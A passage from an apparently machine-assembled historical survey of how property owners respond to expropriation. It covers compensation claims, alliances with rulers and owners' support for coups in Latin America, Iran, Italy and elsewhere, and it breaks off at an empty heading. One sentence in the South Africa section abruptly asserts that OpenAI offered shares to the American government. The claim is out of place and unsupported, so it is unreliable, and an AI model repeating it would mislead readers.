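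Cuba is the major exception. The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission (1972), an American government body, reported that Fidel Castro's government had taken American property "without compensation". The commission certified 5,911 claims worth about $1.8 billion, but decades later the owners had still received nothing. The United States had little economic pressure left to apply, because it had already cut off trade with Cuba and the Soviet Union was buying Cuba's sugar.

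Maurer's result depends heavily on what counts as full value, because a market price already reflects the fear of expropriation. The landowner's holding in the earlier model would be worth 100 if safe, but the threat cuts its price to 60. If the government then pays 60, the owner receives the full market value but loses 40 per cent of what the holding was worth before the threat. An owner who built the business before the threat appeared has good reason to feel cheated by that payment, although one who bought afterwards has lost nothing.

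Accepting the owners' own valuations would be the opposite mistake. Companies that expect to bargain have good reason to open with a high figure, as the American oil companies did when they claimed $200 million. Mexico's older fields were also running down, so past profits were a poor guide to future ones. For an investor deciding whether to hold or sell, market value is probably a better measure than the owners' claims, but it understates the damage done by a long threat of expropriation.

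Who pays investors also matters. When American government insurance covered part of the copper companies' losses in Chile, the investors recovered money that the Chilean government had not paid. That money counts towards what investors recovered, but it is weaker evidence of what a government must offer when it takes property.

Maurer's record also covers only investors backed by a powerful government. The landlords of Bihar had no foreign government to press their claims, and the Indian bank shareholders got better terms only because a court could still compel the government to offer them. Those cases are a better guide than Maurer's to the compensation an owner is likely to get when its own government takes its property.

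## Alliances with parties and rulers

Owners who expect to lose in court and in public opinion can still look for allies among people who hold power or may soon hold it. They have offered money for parties, board seats, cheap shares and public loyalty, hoping for an exemption, a delay or a successor who would drop the expropriation. Albertus reports in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* that Peru's landowners won a delay in 1964, when their allies in Congress amended a land reform law until it was nearly useless. Foreign companies could also turn to their home governments, as United Fruit and ITT did in Washington.

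Some domestic owners have sided with governments that were taking foreign companies' property. In *Expropriations of foreign property and political alliances*, Bucheli and Decker review cases from Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. They describe governments that sought local business owners' support when taking over foreign companies, and argue that these allies expected a reward.

An alliance protects an owner only while the ally stays in power, and it can make the owner a target afterwards. In the earlier model, an owner with a holding of 100 faced an even chance of expropriation with compensation of a fifth of its value, and so could expect to end up with 60 on average. Suppose an alliance costs 10 and cuts the chance of expropriation to 10 per cent while the ally governs, but raises it to 90 per cent if the ally falls. The alliance then improves the owner's expected outcome only if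 the ally's chance of falling is below about a third.

### Mexican business and the National Action Party

For four decades before 1982, most Mexican business owners left party politics to the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had governed since 1929. They put up with its revolutionary speeches and got import protection, cheap credit and very low taxes. Mizrahi (1992), in *La nueva oposición conservadora en México*, calls this arrangement the "alliance for profits", its usual academic name. The alliance came under strain in 1976, when President Luis Echeverría expropriated private farmland in the north at the very end of his term. Several business owners in the state of Sonora then joined the National Action Party (PAN), a conservative opposition party, and helped it win Ciudad Obregón in 1979.

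The seizure of the banks in September 1982 drove many more owners to the PAN. Most of them ran small or medium-sized companies in the northern states. They had lost nothing, and some could hope for easier credit from state-owned banks, but they feared what a president with so few checks on his power might do next. *Mexican Business and the State* (Heredia 1992) describes how these owners openly joined the party and ran as its candidates, while the owners of the largest business groups privately gave money to the government's opponents.

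The bankers had lost the most, but they kept quiet because they wanted good compensation. Business owners whose interviews Mizrahi cites said the bankers pressed the organisers of a mass protest in Mexico City to cancel it. Miguel de la Madrid, who became president that December, paid the bankers generously. He also gave back the industrial companies and brokerage houses that their banks had owned, and let private investors buy as much as 34 per cent of the banks. Tirado (1987), in *Los empresarios y la política partidaria*, adds that the new government required Congress to be involved in any future nationalisation of a whole industry.

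The alliance with the PAN had its hardest test in the northern state of Chihuahua. The party won important local elections there in 1983 with the help of business owners, and the government responded by courting the richest of them. By the 1986 election for governor, the big owners supported the PRI, while smaller owners and the local business associations supported the PAN. The authorities declared the PRI the winner, and many Mexicans believed it had cheated. Business owners marched and closed their businesses in protest. Tirado cites newspaper reports that 2,000 of them marched in the state capital and that half of the city's industrial and commercial businesses closed.

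Other owners worked inside the PRI. They asked it to nominate business people and, if it refused, bargained for favours and posts in the next administration. Tirado noticed that these owners were pleased to see the PAN grow, because opposition pressure softened policies they disliked. The rebels may therefore have helped owners who took none of the risk.

The PAN took a long time to become a useful protector. Big business returned to the PRI after a left-wing coalition did unexpectedly well in the 1988 presidential election, and the PAN did not win the presidency until 2000. By then the banks were private again, but the old bankers, whose silence had helped them get compensated, mostly did not get them back. Heredia found that most of the major banks sold in 1991 went to financiers who had been insignificant in the late 1970s. Many had made their fortunes in brokerage houses, which the government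 gave the exclusive right to trade new treasury bills.

### German companies and the Nazis

Germany's president lawfully appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Ferguson and Voth measured how much investors valued a company's links to his party. They collected monthly share prices for 751 companies listed in Berlin and checked who sat on each company's management and supervisory boards in 1932. They counted a company as connected if anyone on either board had given money to the party, Hitler or Hermann Göring; had helped run or fund a group advising the Nazis on the economy; or had signed a petition asking the president to appoint Hitler.

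By this definition, 115 of the companies were connected, about one in seven, and they made up more than half of the market's value. Their shares rose by about 7 per cent from 10 January to 10 March 1933, while the others hardly moved. After allowing for differences such as size and dividends, Ferguson and Voth estimated the advantage at 5 to 8 per cent.

Connected companies' shares had done no better than the rest in the two months before Hitler took office, which suggests that their later advantage did not come simply from being better businesses. The shares had gained in the summer of 1932, when he seemed close to power, and lost some of that gain after his talks with the president failed. The advantage remained when Ferguson and Voth allowed for companies likely to profit from rearmament, and it never fell below 5.9 per cent in nearly 74,000 combinations of control variables.

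Fear of confiscation probably explains some of the companies' links to the Nazis. Companies were more likely to have these links in regions where the Communist vote was high, and the Nazis promised business leaders that they would defeat communism and protect private property. Hitler told industrialists and financiers the same at Göring's residence on 20 February 1933. Göring then asked them for money, saying that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years. The meeting set up a campaign fund of three million Reichsmarks. The chemical company IG Farben apparently gave the most, 400,000, and Ferguson and Voth attribute 86 million of the later rise in its market value to its Nazi connections. They got that figure by applying the average effect of such connections to one company, so it does not measure the effect of the donation itself.

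The definition of a link is also broad, since one supporter with seats on several boards could make all of those companies count as connected. The historian Henry Turner argued that large corporate gifts to the Nazis were rare before 1933 and that companies hedged by paying several right-wing parties. Ferguson and Voth think the ties were stronger than Turner suggests, but their main result concerns what investors expected in early 1933, and they leave open how many links proved valuable later.

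Alliances with the Nazis did not protect every owner. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had been one of Hitler's best-known backers, broke with the regime and fled in 1939, and the state confiscated his property. In 1937 Göring forced private steelmakers to hand over iron ore fields to a new state company. The government also dispossessed Jewish owners, whom no alliance could protect. Investors were slow to anticipate this. Shares in Jewish-owned companies fell clearly behind the market only when the figures include April and May 1933, after the Nazis had organised a national boycott of Jewish shops.

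### South Africa's early share sales

South Africa's white-owned companies had good reason to fear the end of apartheid. The African National Congress (ANC) had promised since 1955 to put the mines and banks under public ownership, and Nelson Mandela reaffirmed the policy in early 1990. He dropped it over the next few years, after foreign investors and governments told him it would keep capital away.

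Some companies shared ownership before a law required it. In 1993 the insurer Sanlam sold 10 per cent of another insurer, Metropolitan Life, to a group of black investors led by Nthato Motlana, who had been Mandela's doctor. In 1996 the mining giant Anglo American sold control of Johnnic, an industrial holding company, to a consortium of black businesses and trade union funds. Cyril Ramaphosa, who had been the ANC's chief negotiator on the new constitution, became Johnnic's chairman. OpenAI's offer of shares to the American government follows the same logic of giving up some ownership early to avoid losing more later.

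The buyers had little money, so they usually borrowed against the shares they were buying. A group that borrowed 100 at 20 per cent interest to buy shares worth 100 would owe 120 after a year. It could repay the loan and keep 10 if the shares rose to 130, but would lose them to the lenders if they fell to 70. South African share prices fell sharply in 1998 while banks' main lending rate rose above 25 per cent, and many of the deals collapsed. Black investors' holdings shrank from roughly a tenth of the stock exchange's value to a few per cent by the early 2000s.

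The government then began to require what companies had volunteered. In 2002 a leaked draft of a charter for the mining industry called for 51 per cent black ownership within ten years, and mining shares plunged. After negotiations, the final charter set the target at 26 per cent. A company that sold 26 per cent of its shares at a 20 per cent discount to the market price would give up about 5 per cent of its value, far less than it would lose to confiscation. A new law also ended private ownership of mineral rights, so companies had to exchange theirs for state licences.

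Even a company that met the target could not be sure its obligation was over. When black shareholders sold to white or foreign investors, officials argued that the company had to find new black partners. A court sided with the mining companies in 2018.

South Africa's mines and banks are still mostly in private hands, so the owners got most of what they wanted. Moeletsi Mbeki, a businessman and brother of former president Thabo Mbeki, has argued that the country's richest white businessmen invented the share deals to win over the ANC's leaders. But the ANC had largely given up nationalisation before most of the deals took place, and the 1996 constitution required compensation for expropriated property. The early deals did not create that settlement, though they may have given influential politicians a personal stake in keeping it.

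### China's technology companies

The owners of China's technology companies offered money and loyalty to the ruler because they had no opposition party to fund and no independent court to rely on. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later, officials stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.

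On 17 August 2021 President Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity" and urged rich people and companies to give more back to society. Within about a day, the games and messaging company Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan, doubling its April pledge. Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan, about two thirds of its latest annual profit, but it spread the money over the years to 2025 and included technology investment and support for small businesses, some of which it might have paid for anyway.

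The pledges did not immediately protect the donors. Wang Xing, who runs the delivery company Meituan, put shares worth about $2.3 billion into his charitable foundation in June 2021, and regulators fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan that October. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. Officials had begun to ease the campaign in 2022, when the economy was weak and the government wanted private companies to invest again. These economic concerns probably mattered more than the donations. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

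Most of the technology owners kept their shares, but the owners of private tutoring companies fared much worse. In July 2021 the government banned them from making a profit by teaching core school subjects, and the largest companies lost most of their market value. Officials wanted to end that business, whereas they wanted Alibaba and Tencent to keep growing under closer control. A pledge probably protects an owner better when the ruler still needs the company.

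### Why a new ruler may attack the old elite

Owners from the old elite often offer a new dictator the kind of deal that worked with his predecessor. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, explain why he may do better to refuse it and take their property. The most serious threat to a dictator usually comes from the officers or politicians who put him in power. They cannot tell whether he will stay loyal to them or make a private deal with the old elite and discard them. If he ruins the old elite, he can no longer turn to it for support, so his backers have more reason to trust him.

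*A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation* models the argument as a game. Suppose the old elite's wealth is 100 and the dictator can keep 40 for himself, whether he expropriates the elite or takes payments from it. A loyal dictator who spares the elite splits the 40 with his backers, while a disloyal one keeps it all. Expropriation costs the loyal dictator 10 and the disloyal one 25, because the disloyal one wanted the elite's support. If the dictator spares the elite, his backers assume he is disloyal and attempt a coup with an even chance of success, but if he expropriates, they accept him.

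| The dictator's choice | If he is loyal | If he is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| Expropriate the old elite | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Spare it and face a coup | half of 20 = 10 | half of 40 = 20 |

The loyal dictator therefore expropriates and the disloyal one does not, so the backers can tell them apart. But if even a loyal dictator would lose more than he gains by expropriating, both may spare the elite, and the backers learn nothing. If the coup's chance of success rises to 70 per cent, sparing the elite is worth only 12 to the disloyal dictator, so he expropriates too and expropriation no longer proves loyalty.

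Albertus argues that a dictator's backers gain more from expropriating the old elite when that elite is stronger. The money and connections that should make the elite an attractive ally also make it a better target, which is a problem for owners who rely on their importance for protection.

Peru is his main example. The landed elite had long influenced the army's budget and called on the army to remove governments they disliked. The landowners' success in Congress in 1964 protected them for only a few years. General Juan Velasco took power in October 1968 with a group of officers, and those closest to him came from humble provincial families. The new regime expropriated about 15,000 properties, covering 45 per cent of the country's farmland, and concentrated on the largest and most influential owners. It also doubled the size of the armed forces.

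Velasco stayed in power for seven years, while most autocrats in Latin America between 1935 and 2008 lasted less than two. But his long rule does not show that expropriation protected him, because a ruler who is already secure can more easily attack the rich. Fellow officers removed him in 1975 anyway. Most of his officers also supported land reform on principle, and might have carried it out even if he had nothing to prove.

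By the same argument, a ruler whom the old elite put in power should not expropriate it, since he would be attacking his only supporters. Albertus gives Augusto Pinochet in Chile, the Somoza family in Nicaragua and Argentina's last military regime as examples. Pinochet's government returned roughly a third of the expropriated farmland to its former owners. Even so, in 1983 it took over several of Chile's largest private banks when they were close to collapse, and so gained control of many companies in the country's biggest business groups. On Albertus's argument, an owner's friends in a new regime offer more protection if they chose the ruler than if they merely know him.

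### How long protection lasts

A bargain with a ruler may end when that ruler leaves office. *Personalist Property* (2023) examines how foreign investors fare when an autocrat leaves office because of a terminal illness or an accident, which excludes cases where a property dispute helped bring him down. The risk of expropriation rises only if the departing leader had ruled personally, with few constraints from a party or other institutions. While such a leader remains in power, foreign investors face no greater risk than under other autocrats, so an owner could easily assume the protection will last.

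An alliance with a ruler can put owners at greater risk of expropriation if the ruler falls. When the Sandinista revolutionaries overthrew Anastasio Somoza in Nicaragua in 1979, they first confiscated the property of his family and associates. Owners who had kept their distance from Somoza had more time, and some served briefly in the new government.

Institutions can make a bargain last longer. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *Dictators as Founding Fathers*, argue that a dictator's backers use a constitution to write down and defend their rights while they are still unsure of his intentions. In Latin America between 1950 and 2002, ruling coalitions that adopted constitutions survived longer. More stable coalitions may also find it easier to agree on a constitution, so constitutions may not explain all of the difference in survival.

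Some protections outlast the dictatorship. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo (2017) use evidence going back to 1800 to show how departing regimes shield their allies with favourable electoral rules, appointed legislators, legal immunity and supermajority requirements for constitutional change. Chile had unelected senators until 2006, 16 years after Pinochet left the presidency.

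## Support for coups and private violence

A small minority of threatened owners went beyond lawsuits and alliances, and helped to overthrow a government or paid armed men to attack its supporters. They rarely led the fighting. They usually provided money, propaganda or contacts with army officers, disrupted the economy, or lobbied an outside patron. Company papers, officials' reports and declassified files document many of these acts, but it is much harder to tell whether the acts brought a government down.

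### Italian landowners and the Fascist squads

Italy's Socialist Party, whose leaders wanted "to do as in Russia", won 32.3 per cent of the vote in 1919. In local elections the following year, the number of municipalities it controlled rose from 300 to 2,100. Socialist unions demanded higher wages for farm labourers and better terms for sharecroppers, and began planning to collectivise the land. Many landowners feared a revolution that would take the big estates, though no Italian government had proposed doing so.

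Some Italian landowners paid Mussolini's Fascists to break the unions. *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) quotes reports by prefects, the central government's officials in the provinces. In February 1921 the prefect of Pavia wrote that the local landowners' association was paying the Fascists large sums for protection against peasant strikes. In Montefiascone, north of Rome, landowners funded a Fascist branch with 220 members. Landowners' associations also armed some of the Fascist squads, while other squads got their weapons from army depots.

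The squads travelled by truck to beat and kill Socialists and wreck union offices. For *Political Violence and the Rise of Fascism*, Colombo, Magnani and Onorato (2026) collected more than 14,000 records of political violence from prefects' reports. Fascist attacks were more common near main roads and where the Socialists were strong. Towns the squads attacked were also more likely to lose their elected councils, often because frightened councillors resigned.

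The prefects' reports show that landowners paid for violence, but the Fascists might have grown just as fast without their money. To test whether fear of socialism drove their growth, Acemoglu and colleagues compared towns that had lost different numbers of foot soldiers in the First World War. Towns with more deaths had been much like the others before the war, but in 1919 they gave more votes to the Socialists, who had opposed the war. They later had more Fascist violence, more party branches and more Fascist votes. By this estimate, the reaction against socialism explains most of the Fascist violence of the early 1920s and about a quarter of the party's gain in votes between 1919 and 1924. The second figure is rough, since an earlier version of the research, summarised on VoxEU, put it at up to 15 per cent.

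The reaction was stronger in towns with landowners' associations or a larger local elite. Acemoglu and colleagues find that most of the new Fascist votes came from the right and centre-right, though some scholars attribute the party's success to a rising middle class or to disillusioned Socialists. Middle-class voters gave the Fascists their large vote in 1924, but landowners had helped much earlier, when the party had no seats and was losing members. The state also helped when prefects dissolved Socialist councils after Fascist attacks, and when the king refused to let the army stop the march on Rome in October 1922.

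### Iran's oil and the British boycott

Iran's parliament voted in March 1951 to nationalise the oil industry. The industry's owner, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (now BP), belonged mostly to the British government. Mohammad Mossadegh became prime minister on 28 April and took over the company's assets within days.

Anglo-Iranian's British staff refused to work for the new state oil company, and the last of them left the refinery at Abadan in early October. The company also threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil. In June 1952 the tanker *Rose Mary* stopped at Aden, then a British colony, carrying Iranian oil, and a court there awarded the cargo to the company. The other big oil companies avoided Iranian oil and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iran's oil exports fell almost to nothing, and Mossadegh's government lost its main source of foreign currency.

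So far the company had used economic and legal pressure, much as the oil companies had in Mexico in 1938. Britain's intelligence service, MI6, was also plotting against Mossadegh, but it lost its base in Tehran when he broke off diplomatic relations in October 1952, and it took its plan to the Americans. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) recounts that the CIA and MI6 approved the plot in June 1953, followed by Winston Churchill on 1 July and Dwight Eisenhower ten days later. The two governments spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on politicians and hired crowds, and persuaded the Shah to dismiss Mossadegh. The first attempt failed, but on 19 August the plotters and their allies in the army overthrew Mossadegh.

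The company's part in the plot itself is uncertain. Kermit Roosevelt, who ran the operation for the CIA, said the original plan came from Anglo-Iranian. When he repeated this in a 1979 memoir, BP objected and the publisher withdrew the first printing. The revised text attributed the plan to British intelligence.

### United Fruit's land in Guatemala

In June 1952 Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz, enacted a land reform that let the state take uncultivated land from large estates. The state paid in bonds, at the value the owner had declared for tax. The American banana company United Fruit owned about 550,000 acres and farmed only a small part. It said it needed the rest in case disease ruined its plantations.

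United Fruit went to court first. The Supreme Court ordered the government to stop taking land, and Arbenz's supporters in Congress then removed the judges. Early in 1953 the government expropriated 234,000 acres from the company and offered $610,000 in 25-year bonds, or about $2.60 an acre. According to Dube and colleagues, the claim for the same land was $19.35 million, about $83 an acre and 32 times the offer.

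The government answered that United Fruit had supplied the low figure itself. The company replied that a tax valuation was not a market price. Paying owners their declared value can make them declare honestly if they know the rule in advance. With a land tax of 1 per cent, declaring $3 an acre instead of $83 saves 80 cents a year but loses $80 if the state buys the land, so understating the value saves money only if the owner expects to keep the land for another century. But United Fruit had declared its values before the law existed, so it had no chance to correct them.

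United Fruit then concentrated on Washington. It hired Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, who took American journalists on tours of Guatemala and gave them stories about communist influence. It also employed Thomas Corcoran, a lobbyist with friends in the CIA. Dube and colleagues list Allen Dulles, who became director of the CIA in 1953, as a former board member of the company. Thomas Cabot held senior posts at the State Department and United Fruit, and his brother John was the State Department's chief official for Latin America during much of the coup planning.

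The CIA approved a plot against Arbenz in August 1952, called it off in October because of possible leaks, and approved a second in December 1953. In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled officer, crossed the border from Honduras with about 150 men. They made little progress, but CIA planes and radio broadcasts made the invasion seem much bigger than it was, and the Guatemalan army would not fight for Arbenz. He resigned on 27 June.

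### Brazil's business campaign

Shortly after the left-leaning João Goulart became president of Brazil in 1961, business leaders in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo set up a permanent organisation for their campaign, a research institute called IPES. It paid for anti-communist films, pamphlets and newspaper articles, and a retired general, Golbery do Couto e Silva, ran its research group. A sister organisation, IBAD, gave money to hundreds of candidates in the 1962 elections. Lincoln Gordon, the American ambassador, later admitted that the United States had also put money into those elections, perhaps as much as $5 million.

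On 13 March 1964 Goulart signed decrees to nationalise the private oil refineries and expropriate underused land near federal roads and railways. Six days later hundreds of thousands of people marched against him in São Paulo, with help from groups that IPES supported. The army moved on 31 March, and Goulart fled within days. The US Navy had sent ships towards Brazil in case the plotters needed fuel or arms, but they needed neither.

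The political scientist René Dreifuss argued in 1981 that IPES had planned the seizure of power and that the officers were its partners. Some historians think the officers took more of the initiative. In late March 1964, Goulart's leniency with mutinous sailors alarmed many officers who cared little about refineries. Business owners certainly paid for propaganda and worked with some of the plotters, but that does not show that the army was waiting for their signal.

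### ITT and the opposition in Chile

International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate, owned 70 per cent of Chile's telephone company, which Time's *ITT's Big Conglomerate of Troubles* valued at $222 million. In early 1970 an ITT employee urged the American government to fund Jorge Alessandri, Salvador Allende's conservative opponent in that September's presidential election. The CIA's Santiago office instead named someone who could securely pass ITT's own money to Alessandri, according to a CIA report (2000).

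On 16 July ITT's chairman, Harold Geneen, asked a senior CIA officer to pass money from ITT and other American companies to Alessandri's campaign. The officer refused, but the agency kept advising ITT on where and how to spend the money. *Chile* (1978), a memo by Raymond Warren, the head of the agency's Latin America division, records this advice. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975, found that ITT gave Alessandri about $350,000 and that other American companies together gave roughly as much.

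Allende won the most votes on 4 September, but without a majority he needed Congress to confirm him. Geneen then offered up to $1 million for an American plan to block his confirmation. Dube and colleagues describe this as an offer to overthrow Allende's government, but he had not yet taken office. John McCone, an ITT director who had once run the CIA, told senators that the money was meant to unite Allende's opponents in Congress. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT*, Geneen testified in 1973 that ITT "did not take any steps to block the election", but Warren's memo makes this hard to believe.

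By the end of September the CIA was asking the companies for help. On 29 September the 40 Committee, a White House group that approved covert operations, decided to use American companies to put economic pressure on Chile. A CIA officer suggested to ITT that banks could delay loans and manufacturers could hold back spare parts. ITT's executives doubted this would work. The CIA also encouraged Chilean businesses to disrupt the economy before Allende's inauguration.

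The most effective lobbyist may have been Agustín Edwards, one of Chile's richest men and the owner of the newspaper *El Mercurio*. He flew to Washington after the election and met Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, on 15 September. At a meeting that afternoon, President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Allende out of power. Richard Helms, the agency's director, later told the Church Committee he had the impression that Nixon had called the meeting because of Edwards's visit.

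The CIA then encouraged Chilean officers to stage a coup. On 22 October one group of plotters fatally wounded the army's commander, General René Schneider, while trying to kidnap him. The attack turned opinion against a coup, and Congress confirmed Allende by 153 votes to 35. Neither of the CIA's accounts connects ITT or Edwards with the kidnappers, but the official record is incomplete. The agency later paid the group $35,000, partly for what its report calls "humanitarian reasons". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified files, calls the payment hush money and found that the CIA hid it from the Church Committee.

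During Allende's presidency the CIA spent about $6.5 million on his opponents, including $1.5 million to keep the newspaper *El Mercurio* in print. Chilean truck owners stopped work in October 1972 and again in mid-1973, and shopkeepers and business associations joined them. The CIA denied supporting the strikes, but the Church Committee found that one CIA-funded business group had passed $2,800 to strikers. The stoppages worsened shortages, but by mid-1973 prices were also rising at an annual rate of almost 1,600 per cent, largely because the government was printing money to cover its deficits.

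Business also had contacts with officers. Navy officers doubted that they could run the economy, so Roberto Kelly, a former naval officer who worked for Edwards, arranged for a group of economists to write a programme for a future government. The officers had the document, known as "the brick", when they took power on 11 September 1973. The CIA says it knew of the plot and did not instigate it, but "probably appeared to condone it". The day before the coup, it told a Chilean officer who asked for American help that there would be none.

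### Venezuela's two-day government

Venezuela is the clearest case of a business leader taking office through a coup. In November 2001 President Hugo Chávez issued 49 laws by decree, including one that let the state expropriate large idle estates. Fedecámaras, the main business federation, called a one-day national strike in December. In April 2002 it joined the largest trade union confederation in another strike to support managers Chávez had fired from the state oil company.

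On 11 April 2002 a huge march headed for the presidential palace, and gunfire killed 19 people. Generals then turned against Chávez and detained him. The next day the president of Fedecámaras, Pedro Carmona, swore himself in as president of Venezuela. His first decree dissolved the elected parliament and the Supreme Court and cancelled the 49 laws. Many officers who had wanted Chávez gone would not accept this, and loyal troops brought him back within two days. Private television stations had promoted the march but broadcast little about the crowds demanding his return.

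Carmona's decree and the strikes are documented, but his part in planning the coup is disputed. He said officers asked him to lead the government only after they had detained Chávez, while Chávez's supporters believed he had been in the plot for months. On 6 April, the CIA warned American officials that dissident officers might use the unrest to attempt a coup. The warning shows that these officials knew about the danger, but not that they backed Carmona.

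### What share prices reveal

If expropriated companies stood to gain financially from coups, their share prices should have risen when a coup became more likely. Dube and colleagues tested whether prices rose even when the decision to back a coup was secret. They chose CIA operations that aimed to overthrow a government that had taken or threatened a listed company's property, and for which planning documents had been declassified. The five countries that met these conditions were Iran, Guatemala, Chile, Cuba and the Congo. In the Congo, Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba opposed the secession of Katanga, the province where the Belgian company Union Minière had its copper mines.

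The study has 22 secret events between 1952 and 1973. Most are dates on which a leader or intelligence chief approved a plot or called it off, or on which a committee gave it at least $1 million. Each company's exposure is the value of its expropriated assets divided by its market value. The basic equation is

R = Xβ + γE + ε,

where R is the share's return on a given day, X stands for movements in the wider market and ε is everything else. E equals the company's exposure for a set number of days after a secret approval, and zero at other times. So γ is the extra daily return for a company with an exposure of 1, meaning that the government had taken assets equal to its whole market value. Multiplying γ by the number of days gives the total gain.

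| Country | Four days from a secret approval | Sixteen days | First day after the coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo | 22.7% | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| Guatemala | 16.5% | 18.6% | 22.7% |
| Iran | 7.4% | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| Chile | 1.7% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Cuba | −1.4% | 1.5% | −5.5% |

The average gain for a fully nationalised company was 9.4 per cent over four days and 13.4 per cent over sixteen. Real companies gained less because they had lost only part of their assets. United Fruit's exposure was about 15 per cent, so its shares rose about 2.4 per cent in the four days after an approval.

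In the four countries where the government fell, secret approvals of the coups raised share prices about three times as much as the coups themselves did. Guatemala had three approvals and one cancellation, or two net approvals. Each net approval raised share prices by 20.1 per cent over thirteen days, which compounds to 44 per cent for two. Prices rose another 22.7 per cent on the first day of the new government, for a total compounded gain of 77 per cent.

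Several checks support the result. Returns were above their normal median after 18 of the 22 events, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 tries. Similar companies with nothing at stake did not gain. Shifting the event dates by five to forty days made the effect disappear. Excluding days when *The New York Times* mentioned the country and its leader raised the four-day gain to 12.5 per cent. Shares also rose after the approval of plots that the planners later cancelled, and fell when the plots were cancelled.

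Cuba shows no effect, probably because the plans for the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961 had leaked so widely that a secret approval was no longer news, or because traders expected the invasion to fail. Some traders clearly hoped it would succeed, since Cuban American Sugar reached its highest price of the year during the invasion and fell back when the invaders lost. The effect of secret approvals in Chile is also too small to distinguish from zero, so the main finding depends on three countries with one company each.

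Some of the exposure figures are doubtful too. Anglo-Iranian's implies that the company was worth about £2.9 billion in 1950, more than a fifth of Britain's annual output, which is far too high. If its true exposure was greater, the gain for a fully nationalised company in Iran was smaller than the table shows. The actual 2.3 per cent rise in its shares over four days does not depend on this figure.

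The study is good evidence that owners stood to gain from these coups and that someone traded on secret information. It doesn't identify the traders, who might have been company directors, officials or their friends. It also doesn't show that any company caused a coup, since United Fruit's shareholders would have made the same profit from the coup whether or not the company had hired lobbyists.

### Whether the owners caused the coups

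Historians have argued about this most over Guatemala. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer's *Bitter Fruit* (1982) gives United Fruit a central role because its campaign persuaded journalists and members of Congress that a land reform was a communist plot. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), thinks fear of communism mattered much more. Arbenz was close to Guatemala's communists, who had helped write the land reform. One of their leaders, José Manuel Fortuny, later said that the Americans would have overthrown Arbenz even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

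The American government's treatment of United Fruit supports Gleijeses's view. Within a week of Arbenz's resignation, the Justice Department sued the company for monopolising the banana trade, which a government acting on the company's orders is unlikely to have done. But United Fruit had spent years shaping what Americans knew about Guatemala, which few of them had visited, and it could have influenced even officials who had no wish to protect its profits. Without the company's influence, Washington would probably still have opposed Arbenz, though perhaps later or by milder means.

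The British government owned most of Anglo-Iranian's shares, so it makes little sense to separate the company from its patron in the Iranian case. The American government had other reasons to act. It feared that a bankrupt Iran would fall to the country's communist party, and it later had to press reluctant American oil companies to invest there. Anglo-Iranian's boycott still contributed to the coup, because it caused much of the economic crisis that frightened the Americans.

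The United States was also working against Allende before ITT made its offers. The CIA spent about $3 million to defeat him in the 1964 election, and it turned down American businessmen who wanted to contribute. Edwards may have affected the timing of Nixon's order, but Nixon was already hostile to Allende. Chilean officers made the decision to stage the 1973 coup, and the owners' strikes helped convince them that the country was ungovernable.

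Dube and colleagues found that the companies' shares had not been falling unusually in the 20 days before an approval, which is slight evidence that the CIA was not reacting to sudden losses. This does not rule out slower influence, such as years of lobbying. The evidence that owners helped cause coups or violence is strongest for Italy, where landowners paid the attackers directly and the violence was worst in areas where landowners had the most to fear.

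### What the owners got back

Successful coups did not always restore the companies' property, although Dube and colleagues write that they did. Castillo Armas returned United Fruit's land, but the company had to accept a higher tax on its profits. In Iran and Chile, the new rulers kept the oil and the big copper mines in state ownership and paid compensation.

| Company | What it claimed | What it received |
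|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian | £810 million | About £240 million, and 40 per cent of the new consortium |
| Anaconda (Chile) | $320 million | About $253 million |
| Kennecott (Chile) | $217 million | About $68 million |
| ITT (Chile) | $153 million | About $125 million |

Only about £25 million of the money Anglo-Iranian received came from Iran. The rest came from the other oil companies, mostly American, that joined the consortium set up to run the industry. Anglo-Iranian had controlled all of Iran's oil before 1951, so the coup partly served to replace it with its competitors. In Chile, Allende's deductions for "excess profits" had left Anaconda and Kennecott with no compensation, so even Kennecott's third was a clear gain.

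Domestic owners often did well without having taken any risk. Girardi and Bowles (2018) found in *Institution shocks and economic outcomes* that Allende's election halved share prices on the Santiago stock market and the coup raised them by 80 per cent. A portfolio that fell from 100 to 50 and then rose by 80 per cent would be worth 90, whether or not its owner had supported a strike. Italian landowners got weaker unions and lower wages, and in January 1923 Mussolini's government cancelled the decrees that had let peasants keep occupied land. Brazil's generals returned the refineries to their owners. They also passed their own land reform law but seldom used it.

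Some of these gains were temporary. Union Minière had paid Katanga's secessionist government 1.25 billion francs, and it kept its mines after Katangan and Belgian officers killed Lumumba in January 1961. But Joseph Mobutu, the army chief who had arrested Lumumba with American support, later made himself dictator and nationalised the mines at the start of 1967.

Venezuelan owners lost heavily. Carmona fled to Colombia, and Chávez removed disloyal officers from the army. Oil managers and business owners tried to force him out with a two-month strike that winter, and he responded by dismissing about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. He later nationalised telephone, electricity, cement and steel companies, with far less resistance than in 2002.

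## How common each response was

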